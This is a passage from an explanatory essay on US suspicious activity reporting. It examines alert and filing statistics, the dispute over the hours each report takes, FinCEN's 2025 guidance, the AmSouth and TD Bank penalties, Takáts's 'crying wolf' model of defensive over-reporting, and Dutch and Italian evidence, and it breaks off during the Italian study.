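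The report's narrative might list the landscaper's three cash deposits, which totaled $27,600 and were each below the reporting limit. It might mention his insurance if anyone asked him about it. It probably won't include the analyst's hesitation or any disagreement on the committee, and the supporting documents stay at the bank. An investigator who searches the landscaper's name years later will find a report of suspected structuring, with little to show how weak the suspicion was.

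A bank that files one SAR on a customer often files more. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested that institutions report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. A bank that follows this schedule and files its first SAR 30 days after detecting the activity will review the next 90 days and file again by day 150. If the landscaper keeps making similar deposits, the bank will file about four SARs on him in the first year. To stop filing, an employee must in effect conclude that the first report was mistaken, or at least that the reason for it no longer applies. FinCEN counted 416,135 continuing reports in 2019, or 15% of all SARs.

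### Sixteen million alerts at 19 banks

The best-known figures on how many alerts become SARs come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, an October 2018 study of 2017 data. The institute is a research and advocacy group supported by banks with more than $100 billion in US assets, according to Court (2026), who testified to Congress on its behalf. It wants the reporting rules changed and used the study to argue for this. Nineteen members took part, with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion, so even the banks the study calls small were far larger than a typical community bank.

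| Step at the 19 banks, 2017 | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | about 16 million |
| Cases opened | about 1.5 million (estimate) |
| SARs filed | more than 640,000 |
| SARs with a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement | 4% at the median bank that kept records |

The number of cases is estimated from another result in the study, which FinCEN cites in its 2020 notice. Thirteen of the banks reported what share of their cases led to a SAR, and the average was 42%. At that rate, 640,000 SARs would have come from about 1.5 million cases. By this estimate, analysts closed most alerts, but a large share of the cases that reached investigators became reports.

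The banks reviewed about 25 alerts for each SAR they filed, but the share of alerts that led to a SAR could be higher or lower than 4%. It could be higher because several alerts on one customer can lead to a single SAR. However, the alert count covers only money laundering, while the SAR count also includes fraud. Some SARs therefore came from outside the 16 million alerts, which would make the true share lower. FinCEN noted the mismatch over fraud but thought it did not affect the 42% figure.

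At the banks that sorted their alerts by type, 18% of alerts concerned structuring, which the landscaper's deposits would lead a bank to suspect. Law enforcement followed up on 3,545 structuring SARs. The banks rated about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. At the median bank, roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and law enforcement made inquiries about 0.3% of them.

The 4% follow-up figure is the median rate among banks that record inquiries, not the share of the 640,000 SARs that received follow-up. Suppose three banks file 1,000, 5,000 and 100,000 SARs, and law enforcement follows up on 10%, 4% and 1% of them. The median is 4%, but the share of all their SARs with a follow-up is 1.2%. If the largest and smallest banks swapped rates, the median would still be 4%, but the overall share would be 9.6%. The median therefore does not establish the Bank Policy Institute's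 claim, in a 2024 release, that only about 4% of the 640,000 SARs led to any follow-up.

Investigators can use a SAR without the bank ever receiving an inquiry. They contact the bank when they need more from it, such as the documents behind the SAR. But they can also search FinCEN's database and learn from a SAR's narrative that a suspect has an account at a certain bank. Some inquiries may also have come too late for the study to count, because a SAR filed in December 2017 had less than a year to prompt one before the study came out, and fraud and laundering investigations can last for years.

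The government has no complete count either. GAO found that the Justice Department's first annual statistical report on the use of bank reports left out two agencies that track some uses. An inquiry does not prove that a SAR was valuable, since the investigators may have found nothing. But the study does show that most banks with records heard nothing further about the great majority of their SARs, so they had little evidence of which ones had been worth filing. It is also hard for analysts to learn from their cases, because neither the banks nor the agencies routinely tell them whether the ones they escalated were useful.

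### Two hours or twenty-one

FinCEN estimates that each SAR takes the filer 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute estimates 21.41 hours. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes.

| | FinCEN | Bank Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per SAR | 1.98 | 21.41 |
| Basis | 2019 filings by all institutions, with assumed times for each task | 2024 survey of 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets |
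| Designing the monitoring system | Left out | Left out |
| Reviewing alerts and building cases | Left out | Included |
| Deciding on cases, including those that end without a SAR | Included | Included |
| Writing, checking and filing the report | Included | Included |

FinCEN estimated an average of 1.98 hours per report. It multiplied the number of cases and reports by the time it thought each task took, then divided the total by the 2.75 million SARs that institutions filed in 2019. The average consists of about 41 minutes for deciding on cases, 29 for writing up decisions not to file, and 49 for producing the report itself. FinCEN left out the earlier stages because it had no detailed data on them. To estimate how many cases filers review, it applied the 42% rate from the institute's study to all of them, including casinos and money transmitters.

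In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), FinCEN proposed to keep its estimate of 1.98 hours of work per SAR. For the 4.37 million SARs filed in 2022, that came to 8.6 million hours and cost about $327 million, still based on hourly labor costs from 2019.

The Bank Policy Institute (2024) replied with the results of its survey, in which each bank divided the hours its SAR staff worked in a year by the number of SARs it filed on suspected laundering. The staff included those who review alerts, investigate cases, draft reports and check quality, so the average time per SAR also covers work on alerts that did not lead to one.

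A rough calculation shows that both numbers can be right. If a bank reviews 25 alerts for each SAR, as the 2017 data suggest, and an analyst spends half an hour on each alert, alert review alone takes 12.5 hours per SAR. That leaves about nine hours of the institute's figure for cases. At a 42% filing rate, the bank handles 2.4 cases per SAR, so each case gets nearly four hours. These are ordinary times for such work, so the institute's result is not absurd, though it may still be too high because banks that want lighter rules have a reason to give high estimates.

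FinCEN did not adopt the higher figure, replying in its *Supporting Statement* for the renewal that the survey covered only very large banks and did not break the hours down by task in enough detail. Of nine commenters, five disagreed with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours and three agreed with it. Several who disagreed wanted FinCEN to count time spent researching a customer's account history. In July 2024 five trade associations, including groups for community banks and casinos, repeated the objection in a joint letter, SIFMA's *Reports by Financial Institutions of Suspicious Transactions and FinCEN Form 111* (2024). The associations are right that the estimate omits work banks must do before they can file, as FinCEN acknowledged in 2020.

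But neither average measures the cost of a defensive filing. By the time the committee considers the landscaper, the bank has already paid for the alert and the investigation. The relevant comparison is between writing a report and documenting a decision not to file. FinCEN assumed the documentation takes 25 minutes. For a routine report from a filer other than a bank or credit union, it assumed 45 minutes if the filer submits reports in batches and 75 minutes if it enters them one at a time. On these assumptions, a batch filer saves only 20 minutes by not filing. Complex reports take longer, but a bank that files defensively need not write a complex one.

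### A few firms file most of the reports

The ten largest filers produced about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN. That is roughly 2.1 million reports, an average of nearly 600 a day for each of the ten. In 2019 the top ten, six banks and four money services businesses, also accounted for nearly half of the total. Slightly less than 2% of filers submitted 81% of the reports, and 56% submitted fewer than ten each. Most institutions that send FinCEN other reports file no SARs in a given year, and only 11,458 filed any in 2022.

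A single large firm can therefore change the national total by adjusting its software. If one of the top ten widened a monitoring rule and filed 20% more SARs, the country's total would rise by about 1% with no change in crime. At a bank that files five SARs a year, by contrast, the person who decides whether to file may well know the landscaper and his insurance problem.

Large filers write most SARs, so the institute's sample of 15 very large banks is more useful for estimating the average time per SAR than its size suggests. FinCEN was still right that these banks do not represent the 11,000 filers. Money services businesses, for example, filed about a third of SARs in 2019, and they often send standardized reports in bulk, which may take much less time than a bank investigation.

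### FinCEN's answers of October 2025

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) to remove some of the reasons banks do unnecessary work. Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley said in the announcement (FinCEN, 2025) that SARs should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". The agencies said the document changed no law and created no new expectations, so its purpose was to tell banks which of their practices the rules had never required.

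**Cash near $10,000.** A bank does not have to file a SAR just because a customer's transactions are at or near the CTR limit, if it has no reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid a CTR. The landscaper's three deposits would not require a SAR by themselves. Deposits of any size, spread over any number of days or banks, can still be structuring if they were made to avoid a CTR, and banks may keep using automated rules to look for it. The landscaper's alert would therefore still appear, but the analyst could cite the agencies' answer when she cleared it.

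A bank does not have to separately review a customer after filing a SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. FinCEN suggested such reviews in 2000, but the agencies wrote that the suggestion had over time "become interpreted as a requirement or expectation". Banks may instead rely on their ordinary monitoring, as long as it is reasonably designed to catch continuing activity. Banks that prefer the 90-day schedule may keep it.

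A bank does not have to document a decision not to file. FinCEN encouraged banks to do so in 2006 but never required it. If a bank chooses to keep a record, a short statement is usually enough, though a complicated case may call for more. These records accounted for about a quarter of FinCEN's own estimate of 1.98 hours, which would drop to about 1.5 hours if filers stopped keeping them.

The answer on documentation could matter most when the committee decides whether to file, because it makes closing a case less work relative to filing. Its effect depends on whether banks believe it. If an examiner asks two years later why the bank did not report the landscaper, an employee without notes can answer only from memory. A cautious bank will probably keep writing down its reasons, though perhaps in two sentences instead of a page.

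The other two answers could reduce filings directly. Filers marked structuring on about a quarter of SARs in fiscal 2025, and continuing reports made up 15% of the 2019 total. But the reduction would be much smaller than the two shares combined, because the groups overlap and many reports in both concern people the bank actually suspects. The fiscal 2025 totals don't reflect any effect because that year ended nine days before the answers came out.

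FinCEN's proposal of April 2026 addresses the fear behind these habits more directly. FinCEN (2026) says institutions could concentrate their resources on higher-risk areas. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, the bureau also concedes that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. If a bank has a proper program, regulators would generally reserve serious action for "significant or systemic failures". An analyst who cleared one launderer by mistake would be less likely to bring a penalty on her bank, although the bank could still hold the mistake against her.

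## Why banks report transactions they do not suspect

The committee that decides whether to report the landscaper can make two mistakes. If it reports him and he is honest, the bank loses only a little staff time, because SARs are secret and the law protects those who file them. If it doesn't report him and he is a launderer, examiners may later ask why, and the bank may have to pay a fine.

Regulators do punish some faulty reports. When the Federal Reserve (2004) joined FinCEN in penalizing AmSouth Bank, it cited the bank's failure to file "accurate, complete, and timely" SARs. But a report can meet all three standards and still be useless because the customer was never a real suspect.

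In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), Előd Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, pointed out that regulators fine banks for missing launderers but never for reporting honest customers, and he built a mathematical model of this imbalance. Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, was once the subject of a false laundering report. Takáts compared banks with manufacturers, who can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a warning but not for including an unnecessary one, and so add so many that customers stop reading them.

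According to the law firm Orrick (2026), Representative Warren Davidson and fellow House Republicans repeated this complaint in June 2026, telling FinCEN that its enforcement pushes compliance spending toward "liability mitigation" instead of finding risks.

### The missed reports at AmSouth and TD Bank

The Alabama bank AmSouth paid $50 million in a Bank Secrecy Act case in 2004, according to American Banker's *AmSouth Paying $50M in BSA Case*. That included a $10 million civil penalty from FinCEN and the Federal Reserve. FinCEN found in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2004) that AmSouth lacked proper procedures, trained its staff badly, and had departments that never passed on information about suspicious customers. Some employees believed they had to file only when the bank itself lost money.

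FinCEN then described eight cases that AmSouth should have reported. In one, the bank held the accounts of a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Employees at several branches warned managers, but the bank filed its report two years late. In another, a company's chief financial officer embezzled several million dollars with forged and improperly authorized checks, and the bank did not file because it had lost nothing. In a third, someone misappropriated about $450,000 in city funds and confessed in a suicide note, and the bank did not file because the suspect was dead.

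AmSouth had already told the authorities about two of the eight cases. It had notified local police about an altered check for $220,000 and federal officers about a cashier who had embezzled from another bank. FinCEN still counted both as violations, reasoning that a telephone call cannot replace a SAR because the information must be available to every agency that might be investigating related crimes.

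None of these was a close call like the landscaper's, and in most of them the bank knew of an actual or probable crime. Yet a compliance officer could easily learn from the list to file on close calls too, because a timely report would have kept each case off it and no case involved a customer the bank should not have reported. FinCEN also faulted AmSouth's auditors for checking only the reports the bank had filed, without sampling accounts for reports it had missed. The criticism was fair, given how much the bank had missed, but auditors who concentrate on missed reports will not notice unnecessary ones.

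William Fox signed the AmSouth assessment as FinCEN's director. Six months later he warned that banks were filing defensively to avoid criticism.

The TD Bank case of October 2024 was far larger. The bank agreed to pay about $3.09 billion and became the first bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a law firm's blog. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) lists $1.89 billion for the Justice Department, $1.3 billion for FinCEN, $450 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $123.5 million for the Federal Reserve. These total about $3.76 billion, so the agencies presumably counted some payments toward more than one penalty, as FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had done with AmSouth.

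TD Bank really did monitor too little. According to its plea agreement, it did not monitor roughly $18.3 trillion in transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. It added no new scenarios to its monitoring software from 2014 through 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* FinCEN found in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that the bank spent far less than its peers on compliance and did not monitor checks. Its investigations unit had extensive backlogs of alerts from 2016 through 2019. In 2016, the head of that unit reported a shortage of more than a dozen employees but recommended waiting before hiring any. Executives later listed holding costs flat as an accomplishment in their performance reviews.

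FinCEN found that the bank failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. One customer, Da Ying Sze, moved more than $400 million through the bank, often carrying cash into branches in bags, and the bank left his name off more than 500 CTRs. He later pleaded guilty to money laundering. A bank employee took bribes to help launder drug money.

The TD Bank case is therefore poor evidence that regulators punish honest misjudgments, and better evidence that some banks will neglect monitoring if they expect to get away with it. FinCEN penalized TD Bank in 2013 for missing a Ponzi scheme, and the bank went on to process more than $300 million for another. It began reporting the second scheme only after law enforcement asked about it in 2021, and even then its reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity.

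The settlement's terms could still encourage cautious filing at TD Bank and elsewhere. An outside consultant must review TD Bank's past transactions so that the bank can file the SARs it missed, and the reviewers will have little reason to leave out a doubtful transaction. FinCEN also ordered, for the first time, an independent review of whether individual employees failed to escalate problems. An analyst at another bank who reads about that review has one more reason to escalate the landscaper's alert.

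### One transfer, one bank and one government

Takáts's model explains how penalties can produce both kinds of failure. His paper, which a law and economics journal published as Takáts (2011), follows a single transfer through five steps:

1. The transfer is either laundering or legitimate, and only the customer knows which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, that is usually but not always right.
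3. The bank decides whether to file a report. A bank that has not monitored cannot file, because the form requires details it does not have.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government prosecutes the transfer as laundering and the bank did not report it, the bank pays a fine.

The example below uses invented numbers, in units of the cost of filing one report.

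| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Chance that a transfer is laundering | 0.1 |
| δ | Chance that the bank's signal is right | 0.9 |
| *m* | Bank's cost of monitoring a transfer | 1 |
| *c* | Bank's cost of filing a report | 1 |
| *k* | Sets the cost of investigating: a chance *I* of finding the truth costs *kI*² | 100 |
| ρ*h* | Benefit of prosecuting a launderer, where *h* is the harm that laundering does and ρ the part that prosecution recovers | 200 |
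| *F* | Fine for a launderer whom the bank did not report and the government prosecuted | varies |

Out of 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering. The bank's signal is high for 90 of these and low for the other 10. Of the 900 legitimate transfers, 90 get a high signal and 810 get a low one. Half of the 180 transfers with a high signal are therefore laundering, compared with 10 of the 820 with a low signal, or 1.2%.

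The government investigates harder when laundering is more likely. If the chance of laundering is β, the government's expected gain from investigating with intensity *I* is βρ*hI* − *kI*², which is greatest when *I* = βρ*h*/(2*k*). Since ρ*h* and 2*k* are both 200 in this example, the best *I* equals β. If the bank reports only its high signals, the government has a 50% chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transfer and a 1.2% chance for an unreported one. The bank cares about the 1.2% because it pays a fine only for launderers it did not report.

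### Too small a fine, and too large

Takáts calls the smallest fine that makes informative reporting possible *F*∗. Monitoring 1,000 transfers costs the bank 1,000, and reporting the 180 high signals costs another 180. In return, the bank no longer risks a fine on the 90 launderers it reports. Each would have had a 1.2% chance of leading to a fine if unreported, so monitoring spares the bank about 1.1 fines on average. Spending 1,180 is therefore better than not monitoring at all only if each fine is at least about 1,075.

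The largest suitable fine, *F*∗∗, is 6,724, because above that amount the bank reports everything, including its 820 low signals. Reporting those signals costs 820 and protects the bank on the 10 launderers among them. Each launderer has a 1.2% chance of leading to a fine, so the reports spare the bank about 0.12 fines on average. If the fine is below 6,724, this saves the bank less than the reports cost.

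In symbols, let *p* be the share of transfers with a high signal, β₀ the chance of laundering after a low signal, and *I*₀ the government's chance of uncovering the truth about an unreported transfer. Then

*F*∗ = (*m* + *pc*) / (αδ*I*₀) and *F*∗∗ = *c* / (β₀*I*₀),

where *p* = αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ), β₀ = α(1 − δ)/(1 − *p*) and *I*₀ = β₀ρ*h*/2*k*.

If a report costs the bank $100, these limits are about $107,500 and $672,400 for each prosecuted launderer whom the bank failed to report. The amounts are large because the government rarely investigates unreported transfers.

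| Fine | What the bank does | Government's chance of uncovering the truth | Transfers prosecuted as laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 131 | Does not monitor or report | 10% for every transfer | 1% |
| 1,075 to 6,724 | Reports high signals only | 50% if reported, 1.2% if not | 4.5% |
| Above 6,724 | Reports every transfer | 10% for every transfer | 1% |

Prosecutions are the same in the top and bottom rows because the government learns equally little in both. If the bank reports every transfer, the government cannot use the reports to decide which ones to pursue, so it spreads its effort evenly, as it would with no reports, and catches 10 of the 100 launderers instead of 45. Takáts calls this crying wolf. He calls the rise and fall of prosecutions as fines increase the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise.

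The gap between 131 and 1,075 has no settled outcome, because each side's best choice undoes the other's. If the bank monitors and reports well, the government mostly ignores unreported transfers, and the bank then saves money by not monitoring. But once the bank stops, the government investigates all transfers at 10%, and the threat of a fine is strong enough to make monitoring worthwhile again. (The working paper's printed formula for the limit of 131 drops an α. Its underlying inequality gives 131.)

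Very high fines leave society worse off than no fines. In the example, the benefit of prosecutions minus everyone's costs is 3.3 per transfer with informative reporting, 1 with no reporting, and −1 when the bank reports everything, because the bank then spends 2 on monitoring and filing that help nobody. This contradicts a standard argument in the economics of crime, associated with Gary Becker, for making penalties as severe as possible. Takáts attributes the difference to the bank's role in this model as an informant, since a harsh fine changes what it chooses to report.

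The rise in prosecutions from 1% to 4.5% of transfers partly reflects extra government spending. In the model, the government spends as much on investigation as it finds worthwhile, which is about 4.5 times as much when reports give it good targets. If spending stayed at the level the government would choose without useful reports, better reports would still double prosecutions, to about 2.1% of transfers. Police forces with fixed budgets should expect a gain closer to this one.

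### Why fines should fall as the harm grows

Surprisingly, Takáts finds that regulators should fine banks less when laundering does more harm. Suppose the benefit of prosecuting a launderer rises from 200 to 300. The government then puts 50% more effort into investigating every transfer, including those the bank did not report. The bank is therefore fined more often, and the range of fines that produces informative reports drops to between about 717 and 4,483. A fine of 5,000, which produced informative reports before, now makes the bank report everything.

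By this reasoning, Congress and regulators should have lowered fines after the September 11 attacks, because they saw more harm in laundering and investigated it more. They raised fines instead, and Takáts called the Patriot Act's increases "intuitive, but mistaken".

The result depends on where the extra investigation goes, because the bank worries only about investigation of transfers it did not report. If agencies respond to a graver threat by working harder on the reports they already have, the bank's expected fine does not rise, and regulators have no reason to reduce it. In practice, agencies also find launderers through informants, seizures and other banks' reports. More of this work raises the chance of catching a bank that missed a launderer, so Takáts's reasoning holds when agencies increase it.

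Under the working paper's formulas, a more precise signal can raise the smallest suitable fine, although Takáts writes that it lowers it. If δ rises from 0.90 to 0.95 in the example, *F*∗ rises from 1,075 to about 2,064. With better reports, the government has less reason to check unreported transfers, so a bank that skips monitoring is less likely to get caught. The upper limit rises much faster, from 6,724 to 29,584. Better monitoring technology therefore makes crying wolf easier to avoid, but regulators who cut fines at the same time could tempt banks to stop monitoring.

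### Lower fines, safe harbors and a fee for each report

Three remedies follow from the model. The simplest is to lower fines until banks stop reporting low signals. In 2005 Takáts saw signs that this was happening. The Justice Department had centralized decisions to prosecute banks under the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had written in a memo that it had no zero-tolerance policy. Lowering fines works only for banks that are above their upper limit. At TD Bank, which monitored too little, lower fines would have made matters worse.

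Takáts also proposed a safe harbor, under which supervisors would promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period. He thought this would reassure those banks while leaving supervisors able to fine others. The model does not include the effect of reassurance, so the case for this proposal rests on informal judgment about how compliance officers behave.

The current policy nearest to Takáts's proposal is a rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026. Under it, banks with proper compliance programs would face enforcement only for serious failures. The Federal Reserve proposed to follow the same approach in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The rule would protect banks according to the quality of their programs, whereas Takáts wanted to reward good reporting. If examiners still judged a program by the launderers it missed, much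 of the pressure to file defensively would remain.

His third proposal, a fee for each report, deals with a problem that no fine can solve. Suppose software cuts the bank's filing cost from 1 to 0.1, and everything else in the example stays the same. The bank now needs a fine of at least about 928 to make monitoring worthwhile, but it reports everything once the fine passes 672. No fine gives useful reports. If the government charges a fee of 0.1 per report, the bank's filing cost doubles to 0.2 and the suitable range runs from about 944 to 1,345. In general, useful reporting requires

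*m* ≤ *c*(1 − α)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ),

which in the example means that monitoring may cost at most 7.2 times as much as filing.

A fee on each report would make a bank weigh doubtful reports, and would charge the bank for making other reports harder to notice. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks would lose nothing on average, though heavy filers would pay lighter ones. The fee also needs to be matched with the right fine. If filing costs 1 and the government adds a fee of 1, the smallest suitable fine rises to about 1,239. A fine of 1,100, which used to produce useful reports, then falls into the gap with no settled outcome.

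Charging banks a fee to report possible crimes would be awkward to defend in public, especially after a case in which a bank did not report. But the government can also discourage needless reports by reducing the work of not filing. The model assumes that not filing takes no work, whereas real banks write up their reasons. Under the agencies' October 2025 answer, they do not have to. By FinCEN's time estimates, a non-bank that files in batches saves 20 minutes by not reporting a routine case, and would save 45 if it also skipped the write-up. According to PYMNTS, the law firm WilmerHale thinks the answer ends a culture of "defensive documentation". For banks that believe the answer, it works much like Takáts's fee, without charging anyone.

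### Many banks

Institutions that file SARs differ in how much laundering passes through them. In the table, only the share of laundering changes from the example.

| Share of transfers that are laundering | Smallest suitable fine | Largest suitable fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,075 | 6,724 |
| 20% | 259 | 1,369 |
| 30% | 109 | 484 |

Suitable fines fall as laundering becomes more common, because the government looks harder at unreported transfers and the bank's low signals are more often wrong. No single fine suits both a bank in the top row and one in the bottom row. A fine of 2,000 would work for the safer bank but lead the riskier one to report everything. A regulator could set a separate fine for each bank, but would have to know each bank's share of laundering, which even the bank does not know. Takáts's claim that excessive fines cause over-reporting still holds when there are many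 banks, but his advice to lower fines is harder to apply, since a cut that suits one bank may leave another with too little reason to monitor.

Several banks also send their reports to the same investigators. If one of the ten largest filers sends a million weak reports, an investigator has less time for a good report from a credit union. This strengthens the case for a fee, because the large bank ignores the harm it does to everyone else. Investigators can partly protect themselves, because each report names the institution that filed it. They can learn whose reports tend to be of little use and read those last.

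### Reports that carry more than a yes or no

In the model, a report conveys only that the bank filed. A real SAR has boxes for the kind of activity, an amount and a written narrative. Suppose the bank reports all 1,000 transfers but marks 180 of them as strongly suspicious. The government can ignore the other 820 and prosecute as many launderers as before. Those 820 reports waste the bank's money and disclose honest customers' transactions, but they don't make launderers harder to find.

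But the bank has to be willing to mark reports honestly. In the model, the bank has no reason to lie, because a weakly worded report protects it from the fine as well as a strong one does. A compliance officer may still think it safer to describe every report as serious. If the bank writes that it sees little cause for concern and the customer turns out to be a launderer, an examiner can ask why it kept his account open.

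Takáts's extreme result, in which reports lose all their value, therefore does not hold if narratives carry some information. Extra reports still lower the average quality, and they do the most damage where defensive filers write the same thing as banks with real suspicions. In practice, many narratives are half a page or shorter, so investigators have little to judge by.

### Fines for weak programs

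Takáts assumes that a bank is fined for each prosecuted launderer it did not report. He acknowledges in a footnote that regulators actually fine banks for bad compliance programs. A FinCEN director said in 2014 that the bureau brought civil cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures", according to Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026). Taken literally, this policy means that a bank with a good program risks almost nothing by clearing the landscaper, and that the model's upper limit should rarely matter.

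Takáts replies that regulators test a program by whether the bank reports transactions that later look suspicious. The AmSouth assessment supports him, since FinCEN used eight individual cases to show that the program had failed. He also counts the legal costs of an enforcement action and the harm to a bank's reputation as part of the penalty, along with the official fine. A bank that expects examiners to criticize it over single cases may behave as if it faced the fine in the model, even if it never pays one.

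Pressure from examiners can produce good reports as well as bad ones. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that Italian banks reported more after the authorities inspected them, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. In the model, inspections would help a bank below its lower limit and hurt one above its upper limit.

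### Reports that investigators can search

The government in the model reads a report once, decides how hard to investigate, and never looks at it again. Real agencies keep reports for years and search them by name. An investigator who already suspects someone will find the bank's report on that person whether the database holds five million other reports or fifty million. Extra reports can even help with these searches. In the example, reporting every transfer adds reports on 10 launderers whom the bank would otherwise have left out.

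Defensive filing also adds reports on 810 honest customers. If one of them comes up in a search, the report may make him look more suspicious than he should.

Over-reporting therefore does the most harm when investigators read new reports to find people they did not already suspect. In that case, the model's logic holds, because 180 reports of which half are right are more useful to read than 1,000 of which 10% are right. When investigators search the reports for a name, it no longer follows that more reports mean fewer prosecutions. The total harm depends on how investigators divide their time between these two uses, which Takáts's model does not cover. The model's explanation of why banks over-report holds however the reports are used, as long as banks expect penalties for reports they fail to file.

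Takáts also assumes that launderers do not respond to what banks do, so a tenth of transfers in the example are laundering however large the fine is. He defends this with estimates that the volume of laundering in the United States changed little in the years he studied. If criminals did avoid banks that file many reports, over-reporting would have a deterrent benefit that his model leaves out, because launderers cannot tell which reports anyone reads. But the same estimates are evidence against a large benefit, since reports multiplied in those years and the volume of laundering apparently did not fall.

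## What happens when penalties, inspections or filing costs change

Takáts's model predicts that banks under too much pressure will send more reports and that the average report will be worth less. Economists have tested this with American, Dutch and Italian data, and their results conflict. They cannot observe whether a bank really suspected a customer, so they judge the quality of reports by something officials record, such as prosecutions, convictions or the ratings an agency gives the reports it receives.

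### American fines and prosecutions

Takáts compared yearly national totals for fines, SARs and prosecutions from 1996, when SARs came into use. Fines and restitution payments, including those by individuals, increased sixfold from 1996 to 2001. In 2002 FinCEN began fining institutions for failing to file SARs. Its fines totaled $0.1 million that year, $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal money laundering prosecutions rose until 1999 and then declined, in figures that end in 2003.

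This is roughly the pattern the model predicts, but a few years of national totals cannot show that fines caused it. The timing also fits badly, because prosecutions peaked two years before the PATRIOT Act and three years before FinCEN's first fines for missing SARs. The sixfold increase began earlier, but it includes fines on individuals, presumably many of them launderers, which put no pressure on a bank's compliance staff.

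Prosecutions are also a poor measure of the value of SARs. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offense, so a SAR that helped convict a drug trafficker or a tax evader might not appear in his count. He cited evidence that the government put more effort into investigating laundering after September 11, which makes the lack of growth in prosecutions more puzzling. But some of that effort presumably went into terrorist financing, where the sums are tiny compared with drug money and the cases are harder to find. Takáts claimed only that the figures were consistent with his model.

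### Fewer reports in the Netherlands

Dutch penalties for failing to report were far smaller than American ones. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, put the maximum at €150,000. In three-quarters of the cases that reached prosecutors from 2002 to 2007, the prosecutor settled for a fine of €175 to €11,250.

In 2005 the Dutch authorities gave institutions more discretion over what to report. Until then, institutions had mostly followed fixed criteria, such as the size of a transaction. The new list of criteria kept some of these but added any transaction that the institution had reason to connect with laundering or terrorist financing. Reports, excluding those on money transfers, then fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The 2007 total was 1,532 per million inhabitants, compared with 2,152 SARs per million in the United States.

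The Dutch financial intelligence unit checks the reports against police files, tax records, company registers and bank accounts, and decides which transactions are suspicious enough to pass on. Its 2007 decisions give a rough measure of the reports' quality.

| Filers | Reports in 2007 | Share the unit judged suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Money transfer businesses | 188,947 | 22% |
| Dealers in cars, ships, diamonds and other costly goods | 14,106 | 7% |
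| Banks | 5,900 | 48% |
| Credit card companies | 1,415 | 4% |
| Accountants | 86 | 74% |

Dutch banks based 94% of their reports on their own suspicion, and the unit agreed with nearly half of all their reports. Convictions for laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. Unger and van Waarden count about 15 convictions a year per million inhabitants in Dutch courts, five times the rate in American federal courts.

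This is good evidence that banks can report selectively when they have discretion and little to fear, but weaker evidence that the quality of reports rose. The figure for the unit's decisions covers one year, with no earlier figure for comparison. Convictions did rise, but laundering had been a separate offense in the Dutch criminal code only since 2001, so the rise may reflect prosecutors learning to use a new law. Many people convicted by 2007 must also have come under investigation before the reform.

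The same reform also raised the threshold for reporting certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut filings even if bankers had judged customers as before. Unger and van Waarden left out money transfers, which made up 88% of all reports in 2007. With transfers included, the total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040, mainly because Western Union and MoneyGram had come under the reporting duty. That makes it reasonable to leave them out, but the result then covers only a small part of the Dutch system.

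Low fines alone cannot explain the change, because fines were low both before and after the rules changed in 2005. Under the old rules, the Dutch filed about three and a half times as many reports per person as Americans did.

DNB, the Dutch central bank, later wrote that the number of unusual transactions reported by Dutch banks had "risen sharply". It also noted that its enforcement powers had grown over the years and that banks were working much harder to comply. Vixio's *The Fight Against Money Laundering Needs More Focus, Acknowledges DNB* (2022) reports that the central bank had found serious shortcomings at the institutions it supervised and now wanted to concentrate on the larger risks. The increase fits Takáts's prediction about the number of reports, but it does not show whether the extra reports were useful.

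### What Italian banks did after an inspection

Gara and colleagues had much better data. They obtained every suspicious transaction report that Italian banks filed in 2012 and 2013, about 112,700 in all, along with records of which banks the authorities had inspected. The authorities inspected 325 of the 736 banks in the sample and followed up in 192 cases with some action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

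They used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how an inspected bank's filings changed from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after, then subtracted the change at uninspected banks over the same period. If inspected banks went from 20 reports to 26 while the others went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be four reports. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all banks alike, such as a new law. Their preferred version gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region and past reporting.

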